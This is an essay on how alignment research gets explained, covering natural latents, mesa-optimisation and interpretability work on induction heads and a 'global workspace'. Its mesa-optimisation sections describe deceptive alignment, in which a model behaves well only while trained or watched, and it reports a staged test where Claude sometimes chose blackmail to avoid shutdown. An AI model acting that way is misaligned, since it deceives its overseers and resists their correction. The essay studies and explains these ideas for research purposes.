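The reviewers also considered whether Wentworth could leave the formal work to others, so that some people would produce ideas and sketches while others proved, tested and explained them. They thought this can work very well, and gave the invention of the transistor as an example. But his two theorems had been public for about a year and a half before anyone wrote full proofs, and no mathematician had yet cleaned up the redundancy post. They concluded that researchers shouldn't rely on others to formalise, explain or test their ideas unless someone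 has guaranteed to do it. Wentworth's own call for distillers had been out for about a year by then.

### Readers who think like the writer

One of the reviewers, replying to the remark about precision and readability, gave another argument for separate explainers. People differ in how much precision they want and how much intuition they need, and researchers may write best for readers who think as they do. If so, all research should have a second account by someone with a different style, even if the first is well written. The reviewer immediately qualified this by saying that a writer can often find a compromise that suits most people.

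Unlike the curse of knowledge, this argument applies even if the originator explains well. It also applies to a distiller, whose text will suit some readers and not others. It is a reason to choose an explainer who thinks differently from the originator, even over one who writes slightly better.

The comments under the review are at least consistent with this. One reader kept returning to it to explain the hypothesis to others, and was glad to finally have a single post that made people understand. Another skimmed it and was still confused about basic points, such as what counts as a "cognitive system" and how anyone could refute a claim about "most" of them. Kosoy called it a great review. She added a criticism from her own field, learning theory, that if all minds learn the same abstractions, researchers need to study which abstractions a mind can learn with limited data and computation.

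### Soares's review

Nate Soares, who had pursued a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published his own review soon afterwards. He had far more time with Wentworth than most explainers get with a theory's author, including a journey of about 36 hours during which he questioned Wentworth constantly. Yet he admitted that his review was less complete than the three reviewers' account, and he thought theirs was better overall. He had meant to digest the theory properly, but after a year he gave up and published what he had.

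Soares reached the same objection about infinity by asking for examples. Wentworth had suggested that properties of windows, such as their size or tint, are abstractions because one could infer them for any window by looking at others. When Soares found a counterexample to the theorem, Wentworth explained that the variables must never repeat, and Soares realised that there had to be infinitely many of them. He objected that such a theorem doesn't apply to windows, because there are only finitely many. He also noticed that the theorem Lang proved assumes that a small summary exists, when the puzzle is why small summaries exist so often. Wentworth thanked him and agreed that he hadn't paid enough attention to this gap.

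Soares gives a particularly clear case of an explanation exposing an error. Wentworth had argued that markets model intelligence better than single agents do, partly because a market will pass up a guaranteed gain. Soares reduced this to two people. Someone offers a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The next deal gives Alice $3 and costs Bob $1, and Bob refuses. Together the deals would have left each of them $2 better off. But two capable reasoners would see this and accept both, or agree beforehand to share the proceeds, so the argument fails. Soares had tried several times to make the point abstractly, but it got through only after he worked out the example. Wentworth then changed his mind during the conversation.

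Soares's harsher complaint was that Wentworth oversold mathematics that was suggestive at best. A commenter who had asked Wentworth about his progress every month or two disagreed, because Wentworth had always said that nothing was very robust yet. Readers could miss such caveats, but an adjunct distiller would have heard them and could have put them in the text. Wentworth answered that his confidence in the results had peaked around the time of his talks with Soares, though he doubted that this explained the whole difference between the two impressions.

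### Fewer readers

One of the three reviewers later looked back on their work in a comment. The reviewer was quite proud of the list of claims, thought it clearer than anything written before, and stood by the criticism, but was less sure that the post had been useful, mainly because people seemed to discuss natural abstractions much less than before. Wentworth was writing less about them and no longer mentored newcomers in the training programme that had introduced many to his ideas, and other research directions had attracted attention. Some people might also have quietly become pessimistic.

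The number of readers, *N* in Olah and Carter's formula, had shrunk after the reviewers had already put in the effort of explaining, *a*. They could hardly have foreseen this. They wrote the review partly because junior researchers seemed too optimistic about the theory, so if it helped to correct that view, it also reduced its own audience. There is no way to tell how much of the decline it caused. The reviewer's main regret was that their overall judgement, which was much less optimistic than Wentworth's, had not come across clearly.

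### Natural latents

Wentworth meanwhile went on with the theory, now with David Lorell. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂. Each explains the connection between them with a hidden variable, or latent, but they may use different ones. Alice's latent, Λ, is natural if it meets two conditions:

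- Mediation: once you know Λ, *X*₁ and *X*₂ tell you nothing more about each other.
- Redundancy: *X*₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is *X*₂ alone.

Temperature is an example of a natural abstraction. Two separate chunks of a gas in equilibrium have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Apart from this shared temperature, the molecules in one chunk move independently of those in the other.

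If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob might use that also satisfies mediation. Everything *X*₁ and *X*₂ share has to pass through Bob's latent, and Alice's can be computed from either variable alone, so Bob's must determine it. Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as his latent, because each trivially satisfies mediation, so Alice's must be a function of each one alone, which is the redundancy condition.

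This largely answers the objection about infinity. The theorems work for two variables and tolerate small errors, which Wentworth and Lorell measure in bits. In one of their examples, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then repeats the process. Knowing the coin's bias leaves about 0.06 bits of uncertainty about her first note, compared with one bit if the note were completely unknown.

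The theory does not settle how to divide a system into parts. Wentworth and Lorell explicitly assume that Alice and Bob can agree on some division into *X*₁ and *X*₂. Encoding is another problem, because Bob's latent could be an encrypted version of Alice's. It would still satisfy mediation, and Alice's would still be a function of it, but computing that function could be infeasible in practice. The theory does not separate a gear's speed from its temperature either, because the speed alone fails mediation when the patches also share a temperature. For evidence that real minds converge, Wentworth and Lorell rely on other people's findings, for example that different neural networks learn similar internal representations.

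In the forum version of *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell recommended the paper as probably the best first mathematical introduction to the subject and called their paper from the year before "mediocre". The earlier paper used a looser definition, which lets a latent keep some randomness of its own, as a coin's exact bias stays slightly uncertain however many flips you see. That definition covers more cases, but it added a confusing caveat to everything. They felt free to drop the looser definition because they had just announced a proof, in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, that whenever a latent of the looser kind exists, one of the stricter kind exists too. Two readers, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood, found that the proof was invalid. The theorems in the introduction still hold, but that proof was the reason for thinking they cover enough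 cases.

In August 2026 Lorell announced a new proof, written with help from language models in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. It shows that the stricter latent's error is at most 1,771 times that of the looser one. The failed proof had given a factor of 9, and numerical tests suggest about 2. Other contributors have since lowered the 1,771 to 96.

In 2022 Wentworth published an explanation that many people could follow, but its proof sketch turned out to be wrong. Lorell later had a computer-checked proof, but he declined to put it into prose because it was unfit for "even impolite human company". A computer also cannot confirm that the formal statement means what its authors intended. One reader could help with that because they had independently translated the conjecture into Lean before the proof appeared. They showed that the proof covered their version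 too. Nobody has yet explained why the theorem is true. A commenter who had also tried to prove it with a language model promised to spend however long it takes to understand the proof, once somebody reduces the factor.

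## Mesa-optimisation: explainers for a wide audience

Explainers of natural abstractions wrote mainly for other researchers, but mesa-optimisation reached a much wider audience. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) argued that training can produce a model that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and that this goal may differ from the training objective. Within three years, Rafael Harth had published a simplified version, Robert Miles had made videos about it, and Scott Alexander had explained it on his popular blog.

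### What the paper argues

Engineers don't write the rules of a modern AI system by hand. They choose a measure of success, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters step by step to improve its score on that measure. Hubinger and colleagues call the algorithm the base optimiser and the measure the base objective. They define an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective explicitly represented within the system. This definition depends on how a system works rather than what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, because it doesn't search for anything.

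Training could produce a model that makes plans and picks the best by some standard of its own. Such a model is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"), and its standard is the mesa-objective. The mesa-objective is whatever happened to produce good scores in training, and programmers never write it. Suppose programmers train an agent to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things will score the same, and nobody can tell them apart until they enter a maze with blue doors.

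The inner alignment problem is to close the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective. The outer alignment problem is to close the gap between the base objective and what the programmers want.

The paper includes a toy model of when training would favour a model that searches. Suppose an environment has *N* different situations, each needing its own strategy. Training can apply *P* bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the remaining possibilities. It spends *f*(*x*) of them on building a model that can do *x* bits of searching by itself, and has to spread the rest over all the situations. Each situation then gets

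(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *N* + *x*

bits, and training should settle on the *x* that makes this largest. Take the made-up values *P* = 1,000 and *f*(*x*) = *x*². With 10 situations the best *x* is 5, and the model's own search supplies 5 of the 102.5 bits that each situation gets. With 50 situations the best *x* is 25, and search supplies 25 of 32.5. The more varied the environment, the more it pays to build a searcher. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes many questionable assumptions.

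They were most worried about deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser serves the base objective during training only to protect its own objective from being changed. They give three necessary conditions:

1. Its objective extends across parameter updates, so that what happens after training changes it still matters to that objective.
2. It can model the fact that training selects it for a particular base objective, and has some model of what that objective is.
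3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually, either because training ends or because of something it does.

In one illustration, a robot runs through a small grid five times, and training can change it only after the first two runs. The base objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. If it goes to B on the first run, training changes its objective, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A on the first two runs, training leaves its objective unchanged, and it reaches B on the other three.

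In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues called all this "still only speculative". They wrote that systems at the time did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers and that nobody knew whether future ones would. They also acknowledged that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, so it would be hard to tell whether a given model was one.

### A distillation that needed distilling

"Risks from Learned Optimization" was published both as a paper and as a nearly identical series of posts on LessWrong. One commentator regards it as a distillation, and one of the most valuable in alignment, because many researchers were already using the ideas. Two of the paper's footnotes partly support this. In one, the authors say they hope to replace an older term, "optimization daemons", which they thought misleading and too suggestive of living things. In another, they credit Paul Christiano with the distinction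 between a model that adopts the base objective and one that only has information about it.

A newcomer in the same exchange was surprised, because they had found the series very heavy on first reading, though much easier months later. Both reactions are reasonable. Hubinger and colleagues had organised ideas for people who already partly knew them, and their new terms (the glossary defines more than 20) saved those readers effort but made the series much harder for beginners.

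### Harth's and Alexander's versions

Harth wrote *Inner Alignment* (2020), subtitled "Explain like I'm 12 Edition", for people who found the series too long or technical. It draws on the paper and on a podcast interview, Future of Life Institute's *Evan Hubinger on Inner Alignment, Outer Alignment, and Proposals for Building Safe Advanced AI*. Alexander wrote *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) for Astral Codex Ten to explain an obscure internet meme, using the paper as his main source.

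| | Hubinger and colleagues | Harth | Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | A learned model that searches internally, using an explicit objective | A model that runs "an optimization process", shown by example | An optimiser "one level down", shown by evolution and the human brain |
| Conditions for deception | Three, all necessary | Two make it possible, a third makes it a problem | No list; a story that contains all three |
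| Uncertainty | Speculative; no precise definition of an optimiser | Marked as unofficial and simplified; some steps marked as speculation | No full mesa-optimisers known; deception the likeliest outcome in his example |

Harth's main improvement was to contrast two failures. A program trained to recognise cats from pictures of white cats may learn to pick out anything white with four legs. A maze-solver trained where red doors mark the shortest path may learn to search for red doors. Both go wrong in new surroundings, but only the maze-solver searches, so only it has an inner alignment problem.

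Readers asked why that should matter. One suggested that any set of rules has to run as some step-by-step procedure, which could probably be described as a search. Harth replied, "The honest answer is that I don't know", and proposed that there might be a spectrum instead of a sharp line. He had earlier thought his post was at fault, because two people had asked. But the paper already had this difficulty and acknowledged it, and Harth had left out the acknowledgement.

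Alexander's definition is looser but easier to picture. He describes a classifier of cats and dogs that acts on reflex, like an insect, and never considers emailing the American Kennel Club for advice. He goes wrong when he jokes that a dating spreadsheet would be a mesa-optimiser if it became sentient. The paper's definition depends on search, not sentience, and a program that scores every candidate and picks the highest is already searching. *Mesa-Optimization*, another simplified post, departs further from the paper by defining an optimiser partly by its behaviour.

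Harth shortened the third condition for deception to the model expecting to leave training for good. Hubinger and colleagues had also included the possibility that the model itself removes the threat of being modified, for example by exploiting a flaw in its software. A reader who knows only Harth's version could conclude that a system that never stops training is safe.

Harth also misused the term "proxy alignment". He applied it to a model whose goal is a pointer to its own knowledge of the base objective, so that it wants whatever the base objective turns out to be. In the paper, this is corrigible alignment, a kind of success. Proxy alignment is a failure in which the model has learned a substitute goal, such as red things instead of doors, and deceptive alignment is one form of it. Anyone who goes from Harth's post to the paper will be confused. When a reader asked how proxy alignment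 and corrigibility differed, Harth said he didn't think they did, and the post still has the wrong label.

Alexander describes a strawberry-picking robot that has learned to throw strawberries at the brightest light, which in training was usually a gleaming metal bucket. When its programmers test it beside a streetlight, it reasons that throwing strawberries at the streetlight would get it retrained, so it uses the bucket until they stop watching. The story makes the logic easy to remember, but it doesn't show that removing any one condition would prevent the deception. Alexander discusses trying to remove the first condition by rewarding only short-term results, but warns that the model might still care about the long term, as people care about what happens after their deaths.

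Both explainers conveyed less doubt than the paper. Harth gave reasons to expect deception but left out that a deceptive model has to use computation to look for a chance to defect, so training that rewards speed would favour a model that had adopted the base objective. Alexander wrote that people have "limited to no control" over what kind of AI they get, whereas Hubinger and colleagues had suggested several ways to influence this, such as restricting the training tasks or building the search procedure in by hand. Harth was more careful than they were about evolution, which they had offered as an evocative analogy, and explained that mutations are random while training calculates which changes will help.

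But Hubinger's view also became more definite. In a later talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, he argued that deceptive alignment is the default outcome and the source of most of the existential risk from AI. Alexander's essay therefore overstates the paper but is fairly close to the later view of Hubinger, one of its authors.

### Who checked them

Harth's post received something like an author check, but only indirectly and after publication. One commenter sent four corrections, two of them for slips such as writing "Martin Luther King" instead of "Martin Luther". Another objected to Harth's claim that misalignment arises only from flawed feedback, since a model can go wrong even with perfect feedback if the training method favours the wrong sort of solution. Harth fixed this with a brief remark about "other very complicated reasons".

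A reader later asked Hubinger about Harth's argument that a model is unlikely to adopt the base objective outright, and Hubinger thought it was wrong. The reader reported this in the comments under *Inner Alignment*, adding that several introductory courses on AI risk now cited the post, and Harth rewrote the section. Students had been learning a faulty argument until someone asked the originator. Hubinger had apparently not checked the whole text, and the mistaken label remained.

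Alexander doesn't mention any check by the paper's authors in his Astral Codex Ten essay. An audio version of the essay also became teaching material, as part of the AI Safety Fundamentals series. Alexander wrote that he might not be explaining deception well and referred readers to a video by Miles.

### How Miles works

Miles, Wentworth's example of an independent distiller, made two videos on the subject in 2021, one introducing mesa-optimisers and inner alignment and the other about deception. The post *Mesa-Optimization* recommends the introductory video as excellent and is meant for people who prefer reading. A discussion group in Toronto asked its members to watch the same video before a session on the paper. Explainers and teachers evidently trusted the videos, though that doesn't show what viewers learned.

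He described his methods in a podcast interview, Clearer Thinking's *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021). He wants each video to be the best on its subject, because otherwise he could recommend somebody else's. As a result, he works slowly, often abandons a video halfway and publishes irregularly. Small donations through Patreon and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund let him do this without relying on advertising. Wentworth wanted adjunct distillers to write decent things quickly, but an independent distiller with patient funders can take the time to perfect each piece.

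Some of Miles's videos had close to a million views by then, according to his interviewer. By Olah and Carter's formula, saving a million people one minute each is worth nearly 17,000 hours of work. But most of these viewers would never have opened the paper, so the video doesn't save them any time. It matters more to them that the idea they take away is correct. Miles also thinks people who learned something from a video or a summary often cite the book or paper instead. If so, popular accounts and their mistakes have more influence than citations show.

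Viewers asked more questions than Miles could answer, so he built a bot called Stampy. It copied questions from YouTube comments to a Discord chat server, where his supporters discussed them and drafted replies. Members endorsed drafts with stamps, and the bot posted a draft once it had enough. A member's stamps counted for more if others had stamped that member's answers. These weights depended on one another, so the software calculated them by solving a system of linear equations, with Miles's weight fixed at one. The answers were therefore checked by people Miles trusted, directly or through others, and not by the researchers. If he had misunderstood a paper, the members he trusted most might well share the mistake. The project later grew into AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about the risks of AI.

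### Where the confusion came from

Researchers soon disagreed about what inner alignment meant. Hubinger (2020), in *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, wrote in November of that year that he had recently seen a lot of confusion. Some people used the term whenever a model stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong goal. Hubinger kept it for mesa-optimisers and called the wider property objective robustness. He set out how the terms fit together:

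- Inner alignment gives objective robustness, if the model is a mesa-optimiser.
- Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment, which means roughly that the model's apparent goal is good for people.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness, which is competence in new situations, together give impact alignment, meaning that the model does nothing people would judge harmful.

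By this scheme a model that doesn't search can be safe without being inner aligned, because the term doesn't apply to it.

Researchers still disagreed about what counts as an inner alignment failure. If the agent that learned to look for red things fails in a maze with blue doors, Hubinger calls that an inner alignment failure only if the agent searches internally. Rohin Shah, the newsletter writer, judged by behaviour, so he applied the term whether or not the model searches. Wentworth would not apply it here, because the training mazes didn't reward learning anything better. He reserved the term for faults that more thorough training on the same mazes would have removed.

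A reviewer also found Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* confusing. The reviewer imagined a well-meaning AI researcher who unwittingly builds a dangerous system and causes a catastrophe. Hubinger's scheme implies that this researcher lacks capability robustness, but the reviewer couldn't see in what sense. The reviewer wanted mathematical notation and at least one very simple worked model, and remarked that other people complain about the dense mathematics in the reviewer's own articles.

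Outside explainers did not cause this disagreement. Hubinger complained of confusion before Miles's videos and Alexander's essay came out. Harth's post was already out, but it defines inner alignment just as the paper does, and the people who disagreed did not need a simplified version. Hubinger and colleagues thank Shah, for example, for feedback on earlier drafts.

The original definitions are a more likely cause. They make inner alignment depend on whether a model searches internally, which nobody could reliably check. Researchers could observe a model competently doing the wrong thing, and they needed a term for that. The paper had almost supplied one when it explained that a mismatched goal is dangerous because a system's capabilities "might generalize while its objective does not". People could easily remember that phrase and forget that it applied only to mesa-optimisers. The Alignment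 Forum's entry on *Inner Alignment* begins with the narrow definition, then moves to the question of how to aim AI optimisers at any objective at all.

The ambiguity confused newcomers. In *Levels of goals and alignment*, a participant in the Refine training programme describes hearing people discuss examples of inner misalignment and wondering how they knew a mesa-optimiser was present. The participant learned much later that these people had meant different things by the term. Clearer writing by Harth or Alexander would not have prevented this, because each could choose only one of the meanings in use.

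Some researchers have since moved away from this vocabulary. In a February 2024 talk, Carlsmith used "scheming" for what others often call deceptive alignment. The researcher Alex Turner objected to the division between inner and outer alignment. According to a summary in CHAI's *Inner and Outer Alignment Decompose One Hard Problem Into Two Extremely Hard Problems* (2023), he argued against putting what people want into a training objective and then making the AI care only about that objective. He thought each step involved either an unnecessary assumption or a serious difficulty that researchers could avoid.

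## Transformer circuits: originators who explain their own work

Nobody could tell whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser, because that depends on how the model computes its answers, and a trained network is just a very long list of numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those numbers do, much as a programmer reconstructs readable source code from a compiled program. Chris Olah, who wrote most of *Research Debt*, has led much of this research at the AI company Anthropic. He and his colleagues put unusual effort into explaining their own results.

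### How an induction head works

In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied language models with at most two layers, far simpler than commercial ones. One of their best-known findings is a mechanism they named the induction head.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention heads copy information from one token's position to another's. At each position, a head forms a query, which in effect describes what to look for, and compares it with a key at every earlier position. The head copies most from the positions whose keys best match the query.

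Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, use this example. Two heads in different layers cooperate:

1. A head in an early layer adds to each position a record of the token before it. The position of "sat" now carries the information that "cat" came just before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position with "cat" on record as the previous token. It finds "sat".
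3. It copies "sat" forward, which makes the model more likely to predict "sat" next.

A model with one layer can't do this, because the induction head needs the records that the early head leaves. A one-layer model can only learn from its training data that certain tokens are more likely after certain others, whereas an induction head works for any tokens. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their model a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where training statistics don't help, and the heads still found the right places.

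They also checked the mechanism in the model's weights. Each head has one matrix that governs which tokens match and another that governs what the head copies. A vector *v* is an eigenvector of a matrix *M* if *Mv* = λ*v* for some number λ, the eigenvalue. In the copying matrix, *v* represents a weighted group of tokens, and a positive λ means that reading those tokens makes the model more likely to predict them. Induction heads should therefore have mostly positive eigenvalues in both matrices, and they did, to an extreme degree.

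Elhage and colleagues warned that positive eigenvalues were strong evidence of copying but not proof. For example, with two tokens, the matrix with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, but the −1 means that the second token makes itself less likely.

### From Distill to a website of their own

The style of these articles comes from the journal Distill. By August 2018 it had published 12 papers and had more than a million readers, according to an update by its editors (2018). They described the best explanations as "interfaces to ideas", meaning ways of thinking that a reader can try out. Their example was Gabriel Goh's article on momentum, a method for training models faster. While building an interactive diagram of how he thought about momentum, Goh found that his thinking was incomplete.

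The editors estimated that helping an author could take 20 to 80 hours per article. Even if all 12 papers had taken 80 hours each, the total would be 960 hours, or about three and a half seconds per reader. By Olah and Carter's formula that is time well spent, but a few volunteers with research jobs did the work while the readers got the benefit. The editors also had not yet awarded that year's Distill prize, partly because they were perfectionists about judging the 59 entries, some of which were lecture series many hours long.

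When the editors of Distill paused the journal in July 2021, they gave reasons besides the workload. Their advice often came too late, because authors had already laid an article's foundations before submitting it. Some authors offered co-authorship to editors who had spent tens of hours on an article, which would have been fair, but an editor can't be both co-author and judge. The editors also held back several of their own articles, because critics took such articles as a sign that the journal existed to promote its editors. They concluded that most authors should publish on their own websites and ask colleagues for comments, since colleagues respond faster and more usefully than reviewers with no stake in the work.

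Elhage and colleagues did this five months later. Within one research group, the person who improves the explanation can be a co-author, so nobody has to accept or reject their contribution. According to the statement of contributions, Olah discovered induction heads and drafted the article, Neel Nanda made "major pedagogical improvements", and Nelson Elhage edited it for clarity. Several other colleagues tested ways of explaining the ideas. Nanda's role resembled an adjunct distiller's, but he had also worked out much of how attention heads combine.

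Readers of the article can point at words in the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* and see which words each head attends to. The group also released a set of problems and videos that cover the same material. Roughly the second half of the videos dealt with work that wasn't published as a paper until the following March. Olah had built the software for the diagrams, and the group could reuse it, whereas a journal that coaches a new author each time can't save work in this way.

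Elhage and colleagues also rewrote the equations for attention, which are usually arranged for fast computation. Their equivalent form would be far too slow to run in practice, but it shows that where a head attends is separate from what it copies. Later teachers have kept this notation, whereas Lorxus thought the originators' notation for infra-Bayesianism was bad enough to replace.

### What the originators got wrong

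The 2021 article was still hard for newcomers. It reaches induction heads only after covering models with no layers and one layer, and a good deal of algebra. Olsson and colleagues, who included most of the same people, published their follow-up 11 weeks later and defined the induction head in the second paragraph. They also explained that the name refers to inductive reasoning, in which someone who sees that B followed A earlier in a text expects B after the next A.

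They admitted that they had been "a bit vague" about what an induction head was, having given the name to a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. They now defined an induction head by what it does on repeated random tokens. Unlike the definition of a mesa-optimiser, this one came with a test that anyone with access to a model can run, even on models too large for the earlier algebra.

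Olsson and colleagues then made a much bolder claim. Language models predict better as they read further into a text, an effect called in-context learning, and they proposed that induction heads cause most of it. They examined 34 models and ran more than 50,000 tests in which they disabled a single head. Then they graded their own evidence. (MLP layers, which most models have, process each position separately.)

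| Claim | Small models, attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads cause some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads cause most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Three outsiders had to separate the proven claims in Wentworth's theory from the conjectures. Here the originators did this themselves, in a table that takes a few seconds to read. But someone who summarizes only the headline result for a wider audience can still leave out the table's lower right-hand corner, which concerns commercial models.

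The 2021 article also contained a mistake that its authors found later. To measure how strongly one head feeds another, they multiplied several matrices and computed the overall size of the result. To save time, their software changed the order of multiplication. This is harmless for some quantities but not for this one, because one order can give all zeros when the other doesn't. By accident, the faulty measure picked out the connections that induction heads need and hid others. The published diagram showed a single first-layer head feeding the induction heads, but the corrected one shows that two of them also draw on another head, which attends to the last several tokens.

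The basic mechanism was still right, but the model was messier than the article had suggested. An outsider working from the published text would have repeated the tidier picture, and could hardly have found a bug in the group's own software. The errors other readers reported were typos and broken links. Olah left the old diagram in place with a warning and put the correction below it, so readers can see both, as they can in Nguyen's account of Christiano's agenda.

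### Nanda and the newcomers

Nanda went on to write a glossary of the field, build software for examining small models and record himself working through papers. In *A Walkthrough of In-Context Learning and Induction Heads*, he reads and discusses the 2022 paper with Charles Frye of Full-Stack Deep Learning, which teaches machine learning courses.

Nanda had co-written that paper, so the experiments on the curse of knowledge suggest that he was badly placed to judge what a newcomer would find difficult. He seems to have seen the problem, because he made the video for people who hadn't read the paper but only hoped that it was accessible to them, and said he was very interested in feedback on this. He also expected viewers to get more from it if they understood transformers, the type of network that nearly all language models use, and especially if they had read the 2021 article. That is a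 lot of preparation for a newcomer. Still, asking viewers what they find difficult is a better remedy than trying harder to imagine it, since warnings about the curse don't seem to help.

Outsiders who teach induction heads start from a different point than the originators did. The chapter on induction heads on a teaching site by the Bau Lab, a university research group, opens with a question many users of language models will have wondered about: how a model can solve a new task after seeing a few examples in its prompt. The previous chapter covers the algebra of attention heads. Callum McDougall's exercises for ARENA, a training programme for people entering alignment research, have learners write code that detects induction heads. These teachers had the advantage of a definition, a notation and a test that the originators had already settled on.

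### A result with its own publicity

Anthropic's page for *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) gives little more than a title, a date and a link. The company did far more for a result it announced on 6 July 2026. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026), came with a plain-language post, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), code, a demonstration that lets anyone try the method on freely available models, and commentaries by invited experts.

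Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find out which words a model is disposed to produce, even if it never produces them. Let *h*(*l*, *t*) be the model's internal state at layer *l* and token *t*, and let *h*(final, *t*′) be its state at the last layer for the same or a later token *t*′. They calculate

*J*(*l*) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*),

taking the average over all such pairs of tokens in a thousand texts. Each term measures how a tiny change in the internal state would alter the final state, from which the model chooses its words. A single text would mix the model's general disposition to say a word with the use it was making of the idea at that moment, and averaging removes the second part. Multiplying any internal state by *J*(*l*), then applying the model's usual last step, gives a ranked list of words. They call the method the Jacobian lens, and the part of the model's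 states that a few such words can describe the J-space.

The post explains the result mostly through one kind of experiment. The model has to complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers the lens shows "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. The post also explains that they had to intervene because reading the word "spider" inside the model doesn't show that the model uses it. If the J-space were like a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it, the swap would not have changed the answer.

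Anthropic's post is a good explanation, and general readers had it on the day of the announcement, whereas readers of infra-Bayesianism waited almost five years for an introduction that its originators would recommend. The post also drew on the originators' knowledge, so it is unlikely to contain the sort of slip that Harth made with "proxy alignment".

### Who chose the comparison

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory of consciousness in which the brain consists of many specialised processes that work separately and unconsciously. Information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared channel that broadcasts it to all of them. Gurnee and colleagues make the comparison in their title but limit it in their introduction. They do not claim that language models have the theory's full architecture, and they take no position on whether the models have experiences.

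Anthropic states twice in its post that the experiments don't show that its model, Claude, can feel anything. The post covers the architecture less completely. The table compares three features of the theory. Its last column draws on the invited commentaries, which Anthropic published as Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

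| Feature of the theory | Technical paper | Plain-language post | Invited commentators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate specialised processes | None that are obviously separable | Describes them in the brain; doesn't mention that they are missing in the model | Without them, it is unclear what "global broadcast" means |
| Sudden, all-or-nothing entry | Some competition for entry; unclear whether it resembles the brain's | Nobody knows what decides entry | Not yet fully demonstrated |
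| Signals that loop back over time | Absent | Absent | Absent; a key difference |

The missing specialists matter most, because the theory's workspace exists to connect them. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study whether AI systems could be conscious, emphasize this point in their commentary. If the brain consists of specialists that all receive the broadcast, then every computation belongs to a specialist that the workspace reaches. A language model may instead consist of many circuits of very different sizes, and presumably many of them neither read from the J-space nor belong to anything that does. They call the research highly significant but the case for a global workspace inconclusive.

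Nanda was another commentator. By then he led a team at Google DeepMind, a competitor, so he was an outsider to his former colleagues' work, and he explained it without neuroscience. He noted that when a model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it retrieves facts about Jordan as soon as it reaches the name, before the rest of the prompt shows which fact is needed. It has to store both "basketball" and "Chicago" in a form that later parts of the network can use, whatever the question turns out to be. It would therefore be efficient for a model to store each concept in one consistent way, and we should expect it to have some kind of working memory.

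In his commentary, Nanda splits the paper into four claims: that this working memory exists, that the lens finds it, that the lens is useful in practice, and that the memory is analogous to a global workspace. He was persuaded of the first two and somewhat persuaded of the third. He offered no strong opinion on the fourth, which he found the least interesting. A reader can therefore accept nearly everything Gurnee and colleagues measured while setting aside the global workspace analogy in the title.

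Nanda and two junior researchers also tried the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, a smaller model from another company. The lens worked on some tasks, such as recognising misspelled words and finding the same concept in different languages, but failed on planning a rhyme and on arithmetic. For questions with a hidden middle step, like the spider question, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the middle step. One would expect this if the model combined something like a general "Frenchness" with "capital city" to get Paris, without first working out "France".

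Nanda thought his team's mistakes or the weaker model could well explain the failures, and that his questions with a middle step had been too easy. He found the evidence from Claude convincing on all three tasks, and swapping the middle step did work better in Claude. But rhyme, arithmetic and the spider are the post's main examples of silent reasoning, so its readers will best remember the results that his team had most trouble reproducing.

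Nanda was also more cautious about a safety finding. In a staged test, Claude had the chance to blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, but never did. When researchers suppressed the model's internal patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it sometimes chose blackmail. Anthropic's post suggests that the model had behaved well partly because it knew it was being tested. Nanda expected some real effect, but pointed out that suppressing those patterns also makes the model less likely to write the words, which could by itself change its later behaviour.

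Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory of the global workspace in the brain, were the most enthusiastic, and called the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They have a stake in the result, since it supports their theory. But they also questioned Jack Lindsey, one of the paper's authors, for several weeks before publication. They objected that a workspace should admit information all at once or not at all, and that the J-space seemed to hold about 25 concepts, while people hold three or four things in mind. Gurnee and colleagues ran more analyses and found that when the model read ambiguous evidence, its later layers settled abruptly on one interpretation. They also found that the 25 or so words expressed only about six distinct ideas. Dehaene and Naccache were in effect checking how the paper used their own theory, and their questions improved it before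 publication.

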